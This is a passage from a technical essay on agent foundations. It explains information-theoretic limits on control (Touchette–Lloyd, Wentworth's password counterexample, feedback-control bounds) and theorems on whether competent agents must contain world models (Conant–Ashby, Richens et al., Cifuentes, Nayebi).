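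Having to burn bits to learn what *g* contains can also protect region *h* if the agent values *h* a little. Suppose *h* again has 20 bits, all 1s, and the agent values each at 0.4. In the 50% case, the omniscient agent still burns one bit of *h* for every 0 in *g*, since each flip gains 1 and loses 0.4. The sensing agent has to burn an average of 1.5 bits, worth 0.6, to read a hidden bit and flip it if necessary. This raises the expected number of 1s in *g* by only 0.5, so the agent leaves *h* alone. If it valued the bits in *h* at less than one third each, it would go back to burning 12 on average.

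### What happens to the theorems

By Theorem 1, an agent indifferent to a region can take a cheap lunch there without losing anything. The theorem still holds for an agent with limited knowledge if the lunch returns what it uses in every state the agent considers possible, and if taking it does not deprive the agent of observations it needs. Burning bits in *h* meets the first condition because 0s and 1s yield the same energy.

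A gamble that gains resources on average is not always worth taking. Suppose an agent has one unit of energy, and the only thing worth doing is to spend it flipping a bit known to be 0 to a 1. The agent could instead invest the unit in a gamble that returns three units half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble returns 1.5 units on average, but the agent should refuse it because it would cut the chance of flipping the bit from 100% to 50%.

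The condition about observations matters if the region contains information. Suppose some of the bits in *h* are copies of the hidden bits in *g*. If the agent burns a copy before reading it, it destroys a record it could have used. An agent can therefore be indifferent to a region's final state and still need the region as a source of information. Because delay has no penalty in this model, the agent can read the copies first and burn them afterwards.

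Theorem 2 still holds if *u* is redefined as the highest expected utility the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, including anything it could achieve by reading the region. If the region's resources make possible a policy worth more than *u*, every optimal policy takes some of them in at least one possible history. In the 50% case, the blind agent and the sensing agent have the same goal and can reach the same resources, and *u* is 4 for both. The sensing agent can get 8 by using energy from *h*, so the theorem applies to it. The blind agent can't get more than 4 however much energy it has, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

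Theorem 3 needs the same change. If the agent values each of the twenty 1s in *h* at 0.1, it can lose at most 2 there. The sensing agent's policy is worth 8 elsewhere, which is more than 4 + 2, so the theorem guarantees that the agent will burn something. If the agent values each 1 at 0.4, it can lose up to 8, and the theorem guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the agent leaving *h* alone.

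The general result about the Bit Universe becomes stronger for an agent with a sensor. In the original result, an indifferent agent burns all or all but one of the *m* bits in *h* if the other regions contain at least *m* 0s. An agent that pays one unit per reading does the same if the other regions contain at least *m* hidden bits, each of which might be 0. If two bits of *h* were left, the agent could burn them to read one more hidden bit and flip it if it was 0. With 20 bits in *h* and 20 hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the omniscient agent needs to burn an average of 10, while the sensing agent always burns at least 19.

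## How much control a bit of observation buys

In the Bit Universe example, the sensing agent read all 8 hidden bits in region *g* before it flipped any of them. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent can only flip a bit or leave it alone, no sensor could have done the job with less than 8 bits of information. This follows from a theorem about how much more predictable an agent can make the world with a sensor than without one.

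### Entropy and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Unpredictability is usually measured by entropy, which the theory of rational inattention also uses to set the penalty for acquiring information. Five fair coin tosses have an entropy of 5 bits, one toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has zero. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so a bit that is certain to be 0 has the same entropy as a bit that is certain to be 1.

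Learning the value of a variable *A* reduces the entropy of another variable *X* from *H*(*X*) to *H*(*X* | *A*) on average. The size of this reduction is their mutual information, *I*(*X*; *A*).

Suppose that the world starts in a state *X*, the agent takes one action *A*, and the world ends in a state *Y*, which depends on *X*, *A* and possibly chance. A *blind policy* is one whose actions are independent of the state, so *I*(*X*; *A*) = 0. Always pressing the same button is a blind policy, and so is tossing a coin to choose a button. A *sighted policy* is one whose actions depend on the state. Control engineers call the two open-loop and closed-loop control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 that

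*H*(*X*) − *H*(*Y*) ≤ *B* + *I*(*X*; *A*)

where *B* is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy can produce. Each bit of information that the agent uses therefore raises the limit on what it can achieve by one bit.

Their example is a single bit that the agent can either flip or leave alone. A blind agent cannot make a random bit any more predictable, so *B* is 0. An agent that sees the bit can flip it whenever it is 1, so the bit always ends as 0. This removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information, which is exactly the limit. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends as 1 instead of 0 equally often. The agent then removes 0.53 bits of entropy, and its action carries 0.53 bits of information about the bit's initial value.

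Information matters here because neither action can merge two states into one. If there were also a button that reset the bit to 0 whatever its value, a blind agent could press it and remove the whole bit of entropy, so *B* would be 1.

### Why the baseline covers every starting point

In a second paper, from 2004, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a proof that shows where the limit comes from. It sorts the occasions on which the agent acts by the action it chose. On the occasions when it chose *a*, the starting state has the distribution P(*X* | *a*), and the world does just what it would have done if a blind agent had always chosen *a* from that starting distribution. Entropy therefore falls by at most *B* within this group:

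*H*(*Y* | *a*) ≥ *H*(*X* | *a*) − *B*

Averaging over the actions gives *H*(*Y* | *A*) ≥ *H*(*X* | *A*) − *B*. Not knowing which action the agent took cannot make the final state more predictable, so *H*(*Y*) is at least *H*(*Y* | *A*). Therefore *H*(*X*) − *H*(*Y*) is at most *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *A*) + *B*, where *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *A*) is the mutual information between *X* and *A*.

*B* has to be the best blind result from any starting distribution, because the proof applies it to the distributions that remain after the agent has chosen, and these can differ greatly from the one the agent started with. If *B* is only the best blind result from the actual starting distribution, the inequality can fail.

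Suppose a computer holds a five-bit string and the agent enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. The agent knows that the computer's string is either 11111 or 01111, with equal probability, so the starting entropy is 1 bit. A sighted agent that sees the first digit always matches the string and leaves no entropy. A blind agent does best by entering one of the two candidates, but it is wrong half the time, so the final entropy is 3.48 bits, an increase of 2.48. If *B* were this blind agent's entropy reduction of −2.48 bits, the theorem would limit the sighted agent's reduction to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, yet the sighted agent removes 1 bit. The correct value of *B* is 0, which a blind agent can reach if the starting string is certain. The limit is then 1 bit, which the sighted agent reaches.

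Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, states the theorem using the best result achievable without observation from the same starting distribution, but this version does not hold in general.

### A guessing game

A gentler version of this game shows how the value of information builds up. The computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random. If the agent enters the same string, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. The agent tries to minimize the output's entropy.

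A blind agent can enter any string except 00000, for example 11111. This replaces one of the 32 possible outputs with 00000. That output becomes twice as likely, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. An agent that can see some of the digits copies those and fills in 1s for the rest. If it sees one digit, it turns two of the 32 strings into 00000, and each further digit doubles that number.

| Digits seen | Entropy of the output | Fall in entropy | Limit from the theorem |
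|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 6 |

A blind agent removes only 0.06 bits here, but its limit is 1 bit because *B* again covers every starting point. For example, if the computer's string were equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, entering 11111 would always produce 00000 and remove a full bit of uncertainty.

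The first digit lowers the entropy by only 0.09 bits more than blind guessing, while the fifth lowers it by a further 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because it limits the total reduction, not each digit's contribution. An agent that already has some information can gain more than one bit of control from the next bit, just as the second reading in the tiger problem was valuable only because of the first.

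An observer can also use the theorem in reverse, to find the minimum an agent must know. Someone who sees the entropy fall by 2.17 bits can subtract *B* and conclude that the agent's action carried at least 1.17 bits of information, though the true figure is 4. Testing the same agent only on strings that end in 1 gives a closer estimate. The starting entropy is then 4 bits and the agent always guesses correctly, so it must have at least 3 bits. An agent's knowledge is easiest to detect when a blind agent can achieve nothing. In the harsher version of the game, where a wrong guess produces a random string, *B* is 0 and the same test shows that the agent has at least 4 bits.

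### Information that goes unused

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so an agent can have plenty of information and achieve little. An agent in the guessing game that sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each never matches the string. Its action carries 5 bits of information about the state, but the output still has 5 bits of entropy, slightly more than a blind agent would leave. If no action has any effect on the world, information gives the agent no control at all.

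Information can also go to waste when an agent relies too heavily on it. In Touchette and Lloyd's single-bit example, suppose the bit is already 0 with a probability of 90%, the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, and the agent flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1. The bit then ends up as 1 exactly when the sensor is wrong, which is 10% of the time. The agent has gathered 0.21 bits of information, but the bit is no more predictable than if the agent had done nothing. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the extra entropy it removes per bit of information gathered, which is zero here.

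### A password that unlocks a million bits

The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whether a similar rule holds for an agent's ability to bring about whatever it wants. He conjectured that observing *N* more bits allows an agent to perform at most *N* more bits of optimisation.

Wentworth measured optimisation by imagining an agent whose goal is a long string of fair coin tosses. The agent chooses its action based on the goal and on what it observes. The amount of optimisation is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome under the best policy, which is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal by seeing the outcome. This is zero if the agent has no influence over the outcome, and can be 10 bits if the agent can choose freely among 1,024 outcomes.

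In simple cases the conjecture looks right. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the agent's bit matches a hidden random bit and 1 otherwise. If the agent can't see the hidden bit, it has no control over the outcome. If it can, it can choose either outcome, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of optimisation.

But the conjecture is false. In the counterexample, the agent submits a 50-bit password and a million-bit message. The outcome is the message if the password is correct and 0 otherwise. A blind agent guesses the password correctly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so it conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that has seen the password conveys a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimisation.

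One bit of observation can add far more than one bit of control. Suppose the agent submits an *n*-digit binary number, and the outcome is that number if its last digit matches a hidden bit, and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the hidden bit can always convey the other *n* − 1 digits, while a blind agent's message gets through only half the time. Seeing the bit therefore roughly doubles the agent's control, however large *n* is. Wentworth guessed that one bit might at most roughly double an agent's control. This cannot be exactly right, because in the matching example one bit raised the agent's control from 0 to 1.

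The theorem and the counterexample are compatible because they use different measures. Entropy depends on how predictable the outcome is under one policy, while Wentworth's measure depends on how many different outcomes the agent could choose between. In the password example, a blind agent almost always gets an outcome of 0, and an agent with the password and a fixed message always gets that message. Both outcomes are highly predictable, so the password hardly helps as measured by entropy, though it adds a million bits by Wentworth's measure.

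### Who built the lock

One objection to the counterexample is that the password contributes little to the result, because someone has already built a system that will carry out a million-bit instruction for anyone who has the key. Dissatisfied with the counterexample for this reason, dr s (2023) examined what a lock requires in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, using a world that consists of a single long string of bits. The laws of this world are reversible, as the laws of physics are thought to be at the microscopic level, so they can move information but never erase it.

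The counterexample holds even in a reversible world, so there is still no fixed limit on how much optimisation one bit can make possible. But the agent needs two other things. One is fuel, meaning spare bits whose values are known. With the most efficient three-bit operation, the simplest lock uses up two of these bits and leaves their values unpredictable, much like the bits that the agent burns in the Bit Universe.

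The agent must also know the world's laws, since a password is useless unless the agent knows what it opens. Storing the laws as a complete list of operations would always take more bits than the agent could control. In a world of a million bits, a list of the operations that swap one block of 1,000 bits for another takes about 80,000 bits. But because the operations follow a pattern, a short program that repeats one step can specify them in about 90 bits. Real laws can be compressed in the same way because they are the same everywhere.

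This explains some of the most striking cases in which a little information gives a lot of control. Specifying which catalyst turns nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia takes few bits, and that knowledge has allowed people to make enormous quantities of fertiliser. Which catalyst works is a fact about the laws of nature, so an agent can reuse it indefinitely. Facts about the state of the world are less reusable, since a chemist still has to know what is in each tank.

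The amount of control an agent gains from a bit of observation varies. It is large for an agent that knows the laws of its world and can reach things that respond to short keys, such as bank accounts, safes and weapons. An agent in a world without such things would have to observe far more to achieve as much.

### More than one step

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers only a single action, which is why Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) call its model simplified in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. The obvious extension to several actions adds up the information the agent uses at each step. Bania calls the resulting bound "very weak" because only at least one policy is guaranteed to satisfy it. Other policies can violate it, since the sum leaves out what the agent remembers from earlier observations.

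Bania's own bound concerns expected loss and applies over any number of steps. An agent can do better than the best blind policy only if its actions carry some information about the states the world passes through, and the improvement is at most some non-decreasing function of that information. In its general form, this is close to a definition, because the function is the best improvement that any policy with that much information can achieve. The bound is more informative when one can calculate the function.

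Bania analyzes an agent that has to cancel a random displacement with one push, where the loss is the square of the remaining distance. If the displacement and the sensor's errors follow normal distributions, each bit of information divides the smallest achievable loss by four. The first bit cuts a loss of 1 to 0.25 and the second cuts it to 0.0625, so in this case each bit reduces the loss by less than the one before.

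Over several steps, an agent can also act to create information. In another of Bania's examples, the agent starts at position 1 and has two pushes to reach 0, but it doesn't know whether a push moves it in the intended direction or the opposite one. If both are equally likely, a blind agent can do no better than stay where it is, for a loss of 1. A sighted agent can push by any amount, see which way it moves, and use the second push to reach 0 exactly, so its loss is zero even if the first push takes it further from the target.

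Many agents have no final step, because they have to keep something in place for as long as they operate. Such an agent may need a sensor just to keep its uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd consider a chaotic system in which small differences grow whatever the controller does. If every available action doubles the range of positions the system might be in, *B* is −1, and the agent must gather at least 1 bit per step to offset the increase.

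Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove a general result of this kind for random systems that a controller holds in a steady state. The controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if the control stopped. Their simplest example is a bit that flips at random, which the controller tries to keep at 0. If the bit is to be 0 with probability ρ, the minimum rate is

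γ(2ρ − 1) log₂(ρ / (1 − ρ))

bits per unit of time, where γ is the rate of random flips. Take the average time between random flips as the unit. Keeping the bit at 0 for 70% of the time then takes 0.49 bits per unit, 90% takes 2.54, and 99% takes 6.50. The bit never holds more than one bit of information, but a controller that wants to catch every error quickly has to keep checking.

The controller that needs the least information also introduces some errors by design. At the 70% target, it sometimes flips a correct bit to 1, at 0.43 times the rate of the random flips, and corrects wrong bits more often to make up for this. A controller that only corrected errors would need more information for the same result. Real controllers often fall short of the limit. Leighton and colleagues find that bacteria such as *E. coli*, which swim towards food by alternating straight runs with random tumbles,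 steer markedly worse than the best possible controller with the same rate of information. Part of the reason is that they can sense only whether conditions are improving, not which way they are facing.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (2026) derives a lower bound on an agent's total cost in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The bound follows from a cap on the mutual information between the state and the observation, summed over all steps.

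### Steering towards a goal

A weakness of all the results about entropy is that an agent can make the world predictable without making it better. In the Bit Universe, a blind agent could remove all uncertainty about region *g* by burning every bit in it, but the region would then contain only Xs, which are worthless to the agent.

If the theorem used expected utility instead of entropy, its limit would rule nothing out. The baseline would be the largest improvement a blind agent could make from any starting distribution, including one in which the password happens to be the one it enters, and no agent can do better than that. A call for applicants, *work with me on agent foundations independent fellowship*, lists extending the theorem to utility, or to several steps, among its suggested projects.

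A theorem from August 2026 takes an intermediate approach. The goal is a probability distribution *G* over outcomes, and the agent's loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between *G* and the distribution *P* that the agent actually produces. This divergence, Σ *G*(*y*) log₂(*G*(*y*) / *P*(*y*)), is zero when the two match. It is calculated for each starting state and then averaged. If the goal is for one particular outcome to happen every time, the loss in each state is −log₂ of the probability that the agent achieves it.

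The theorem means that the information an agent's action carries about the state must be at least the best blind policy's loss, minus the agent's own loss, minus a correction. The correction is zero if the agent meets its goal exactly. Unlike *B*, the blind policy's loss is calculated for the actual starting distribution, so the result is no weaker if the world would be easy to control from some other starting point.

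An umbrella example shows the difference. An agent has to go out to complete a task, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. It succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella in rain or without one in dry weather. It fails if it goes out wrongly equipped or stays at home.

Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time in either kind of weather. It must be getting information about the weather, but the Touchette–Lloyd theorem cannot establish this. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the agent's result has 0.08, so entropy has fallen by 0.92 bits. A blind agent that always stays at home fails every time, so its result has no entropy and the whole bit is removed. *B* is therefore at least 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the first agent has at least −0.08 bits of information, which is trivial because information is never negative.

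Under the new measure, staying at home is the worst policy, with an infinite loss. A blind agent's best policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. The agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a loss of about 0.01 bits. Even after the correction, the difference between these two losses is large enough to prove that the agent's choice depends on the weather. For an agent that always succeeds, there is no correction, and the theorem guarantees one full bit, the amount needed to know whether it is raining.

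Goals of this form can also require unpredictability. A poker player with a fairly strong hand may do best to raise, call and fold with specific probabilities, because opponents could exploit a fixed habit. That mixture would be poor control if measured by entropy, but it is successful under the new measure if the probabilities are right.

The best blind policy can be hard to find directly, but an iterative procedure converges on it if every outcome the goal calls for is possible in every starting state. The procedure starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that produce outcomes the current policy produces too rarely. The calculation needs only the laws of the world and the frequency of each starting state. An observer who sees an agent reach its goal every time can therefore calculate the least the agent must know about the state, without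 examining how it chooses its actions.

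## Whether a capable agent must have a map of its world

The limits on control concern what an agent knows about the state when it acts. An agent may also have a map, or world model, which it can use to work out what its actions would do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent agents don't need one, because the world is its own best model and an agent can look at it directly. Several theorems seem to show that they do, but the theorems use different definitions of a map. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", since people use the term for video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict the next state.

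### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), whose title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, is now a well-known slogan. They wanted to show that anyone designing a regulator must build a model of the system. For example, the regulator might be an airport's control tower and the system might be the aircraft around it. The regulator's action and the system's state together determine an outcome, and a regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem also uses entropy to measure control.

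All the actions that an optimal regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing the one whose outcome was already more common, so it would not be optimal. Because the outcome is the same, the regulator can always take the same action in a given state without changing its results. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one action for each state, and Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

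This is a very weak kind of model. An agent that can reset a random bit to 0 does best by always resetting it without checking its value, so its action is a constant function of the state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator. If there are two reset buttons, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them does just as well, but its actions are not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators but say only that they are "unnecessarily complex".

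### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. A thermostat that must keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees illustrates the idea. Each minute, the temperature rises one degree if the heater is on and falls one degree if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature falls to 20, turns it off when it rises to 24, and otherwise leaves the heater alone.

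If the heater is on and the temperature is between 19 and 23, or the heater is off and the temperature is between 21 and 25, one of these two conditions will hold every minute from then on. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the temperature is between 19 and 23, and "off" as a belief that it is between 21 and 25. These beliefs change correctly as new readings arrive. Virgo and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists for any agent that keeps a deterministic system within acceptable limits, even if its sensors reveal only part of the state. The beliefs are sets of possible states, without probabilities.

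The observer has some choice about which beliefs to attribute. The ranges 20 to 23 and 21 to 24 would work equally well for this thermostat, and nothing inside it determines which pair is right. The model can also be trivial. A doorstop does its job by existing, so the theorem applies to it, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They reject the conclusion that a designer must begin by building a model, since a good regulator may be more like the doorstop than the detective.

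### Reading a map from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues require more of the agent, so they can conclude more about it. Their agent must be able to pursue many different goals on request in a world whose state it can see. The world has a finite number of states, its laws do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A map here means an estimate of each transition probability.

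Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this from the agent. The observer offers the agent a goal that requires it to move left or right and then press the button ten times. If the agent moves left, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times, and if it moves right, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. The observer asks which way the agent would move for each value of *k* from 0 to 10.

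| *k* | Chance of success after moving left | Chance of success after moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect agent moves right for every *k* up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The observer divides the switching point by the number of presses and gets 7/10, which is the correct probability. The observer needs to see only the agent's first moves, not the button or the inside of the agent.

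The observer's estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. Regret here is a proportion, so an agent with a regret of at most 50% succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. It must move right when *k* is 5 and left when *k* is 8, since the other choice would succeed less than half as often as the better one. It could move either way when *k* is 6 or 7, so the observer's estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

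Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate always satisfies

|estimate − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *p* is the true probability, δ is the agent's maximum regret, and *n* is the depth of the goals, meaning the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. Each press takes two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for the required result, and the first move adds another. Fifty presses therefore give a depth of 101. For a probability of 0.5 and an agent with no regret, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. The bound is loose in this case. An agent with no regret switches at the median number of openings, which is never more than one away from the average, so the error cannot exceed 1/50, or 0.02.

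As long as regret stays below 100%, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. An agent that often fails at very long tasks must still have an accurate map if it does almost as well as possible. Rare events are an exception. If the button works once in a thousand presses, the bound on the error at a depth of 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. An agent that assumed the button never worked would make the right choices on all these goals.

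An agent with only one-step goals doesn't need a map of its world. Suppose an agent always presses a red button rather than a green one to open a door. If the agent is optimal, the red button is at least as likely to work as the green one, but the two could work 2% and 1% of the time, or 99% and 98%. Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect policy for one-step goals places no limit on any individual transition probability.

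They also tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using simpler goals than those in the proof. For goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained. The theorem didn't cover these agents, because they all failed completely at some goals, but the method still worked. The experiment supports the recovery method, but because the agents already planned with explicit maps, it doesn't test whether an agent built without a map develops one.

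### Agents that randomise

The proof requires an agent that always responds to the same goal with the same first move. An agent that randomises can limit its regret with less knowledge. If it tosses a coin to choose between left and right, it succeeds half the time whatever *k* is. The best possible agent succeeds at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's regret on these goals never exceeds 50%, although it knows nothing about the button.

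*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent with a regret below 50% cannot hide its knowledge in this way. When one side is much more likely to succeed, the agent has to choose it more than half the time, so the observer can look for the value of *k* at which the agent's preference changes. The guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise, as the limits below show for a probability of 0.5 and a depth of 101.

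| Maximum regret | Largest error, no randomising | Largest error, randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.11 | no guarantee |

For any fixed regret, both limits eventually shrink at the same rate, so halving the error takes about four times the depth. Cifuentes describes the convergence as slower, but the rate is slower only for nearly perfect agents. Richens and colleagues show that when such an agent doesn't randomise, doubling the depth roughly halves the error.

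A second result from Cifuentes uses simpler goals, in response to the worry that the original ones are too complicated for any real agent. A goal such as "the door opens exactly 25 times in 50 presses" has about 126 trillion ways to succeed, because each possible order of openings and failures counts separately. The new goals have only two, such as one opening or several failures in a row. Suppose an agent would rather aim for three failures in a row than one opening, but would rather aim for one opening than four failures in a row. If the agent is optimal and the door opens with probability *p*, then (1 − *p*)³ ≥ *p* ≥ (1 − *p*)⁴, so *p* lies between 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that don't randomise and have a regret below 50%, the error falls faster with these goals than the general limit for the original ones.

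### Goals about states the agent cannot see

Cifuentes then drops the assumption that the agent can see the state, so the world becomes a POMDP. The guarantee for randomising agents holds unchanged. This is surprising because the guarantee covers even a world in which every state looks the same to the agent.

This is because the goals refer to the true state and have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can do no better than act at random. It will eventually press the button the required number of times, and each press is as likely to open the door as it would be if the agent could see. The agent may achieve its goal without ever finding out. It only needs to know how likely the button is to work, so that it can choose its first move.

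An agent in such a world could not have learned this probability through its own sensors, since they always give the same signal, so someone would have had to build the knowledge in. The theorem establishes what a competent agent must know, but not whether the agent could have learned it.

The result depends on the goals referring to states and carrying no penalty for delay. If a goal refers to observations instead, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't have to know any of the transition probabilities. If delay counts against the agent, acting at random may no longer be optimal, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem could be false.

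### What an agent must remember

A belief state is all the memory an agent needs when it cannot see the state, and Nayebi asks whether the agent must have anything like one. Nayebi's agent bets on its future observations. It chooses one of two opposite predictions, carries out a prescribed series of actions, and succeeds if its prediction comes true.

The main tool is a lemma that connects regret to wrong bets. Let *m* be the margin of a bet, meaning how far the probability of each side is from one half. If the agent picks the less likely side with probability *w*, its regret is

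δ = *w* × 4*m* ÷ (1 + 2*m*)

If one side wins with probability 0.75, the margin is 0.25 and the fraction is 2/3. An agent with a regret of 5% on such bets picks the wrong side 0.05 ÷ (2/3) = 7.5% of the time. It then wins with probability 0.925 × 0.75 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.7125, which is 95% of the best possible 0.75. When the margin is larger, the same regret allows fewer wrong bets. When the margin is very small, we can learn almost nothing from regret, because an agent could pick the wrong side every time on bets of 51 to 49 and still have a regret of less than 5%.

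Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average, so the agent's mistakes may be concentrated on particular bets. If the agent's average regret is 5% but only half of its bets have a margin of at least 0.25, it could pick the wrong side on up to 15% of that half.

The theorem about memory compares two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. In the tiger problem, suppose one agent has heard the tiger on the left twice, and another has heard it on the right three times and then on the left once. The next sound will come from the left with probability 0.83 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. An agent that remembered only the latest sound would have to bet the same way in both cases. It would be right half the time on average, compared with 83% for an agent that could tell the cases apart, so its regret would be about 40%. Any agent with lower regret on this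 pair must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

The strength of this conclusion depends on the tests. If a tenth of the tests involve such a pair and the agent makes no other mistakes, confusing the two histories gives it an average regret of only 4%. So an agent with an average regret of 5% might still remember only the latest sound.

A memory that meets this requirement need not hold probabilities. An agent that thinks one side is 60% likely will make the same bet as an agent that thinks it is 90% likely. Nayebi proves that the same choices can be perfect on every bet of this kind in two worlds with different probabilities. To learn the probabilities, the observer has to let the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the event to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one must think the event is between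 60% and 70% likely. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated probabilities is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises that limit to 0.15.

The option of walking away in the single-round tiger problem plays the same role as a lottery, because the agent must distinguish a belief of 0.85 from one of 0.97 to use it well. Long goals were necessary earlier because ten presses of a button turn a probability into a number of openings, which the agent can compare with *k*. If the agent can compare the button with a lottery instead, a single press is enough.

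### How the two extensions differ

Nayebi contrasts this work with earlier results that recover a map in fully observed settings or, in Cifuentes's case, under "fully observed goals". The phrase is accurate in that Cifuentes defines success by the true state, but it could wrongly suggest that the agent can see whether it has succeeded, which it often can't in that model.

Nayebi studies bets about observations, the case Cifuentes leaves for future work. In a world where every state looks the same, the two approaches lead to opposite answers, but they don't contradict each other because the agent's tasks differ. An agent that must bring about hidden events has to know how likely those events are, while one that must only predict its own observations has nothing to learn or remember, because the next observation is always the same.

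They also use different standards of competence. Cifuentes limits the agent's regret on every goal, while Nayebi limits the average, which is more realistic for an agent that is good at some tasks and very bad at others. But the resulting map is less accurate. For fully observed worlds, Nayebi's limit on the map's average error includes a term proportional to the agent's average regret. This term does not shrink as the goals get deeper, because the agent may be failing on the goals that would have revealed what it doesn't know.

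### How much of a map

One objection to these theorems is that the goals are really questions about the map. Asking an agent whether a door will open more than seven times in ten is more or less asking for the probability. Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural and consider an agent that maximises a single reward instead. The world has *n* states and *m* actions, and the agent sees the state. An observer initially considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal. They prove that this gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the transition probabilities, whatever the reward is, as long as some states are worth more than others.

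The proof works by counting policies. A policy picks one of *m* actions in each of *n* states, so there are *mⁿ* policies. Swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Learning which policy is optimal therefore leaves only 1/*mⁿ* of those worlds.

For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full map would need 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy contains only a small part of it. A doorstop has only one possible action, so the formula gives zero bits. By contrast, an observer who knew that always pressing the reset button was optimal would learn something about what the buttons do. This is true even though the policy is blind and the agent's actions carry no information about the state.

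An agent that is competent at many goals needs more of the map, but only the parts that those goals test. Because general agents do not perform equally well at everything, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives separate guarantees for individual transitions, each based on the goals that involve it. Even a perfect list of transition probabilities does not always show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi describes two worlds equivalent to a pair of machines, each with two buttons, a light and a hidden coin that is tossed at every press. In one machine, either button turns the light on if the coin lands heads. In the other, the first button works the same way, but the second turns the light on if the coin lands tails. Either button turns on the light half the time in both machines, so no goal about what will happen can distinguish them. But if the agent has just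 pressed the first button and the light came on, pressing the second instead would also have turned it on in one machine but not in the other.

The map also need not be a separate part of the agent. A large table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem, although nothing in it would look like a description of a button or a door. They say they have shown that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result is therefore compatible with part of Brooks's position. An agent may do without an explicit model, but if it is good at enough long tasks, an observer can work one out from its choices.

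However, the observer must first know that the agent is competent. If the agent merely acts well according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, including any wrong ones.

### Where the map comes from

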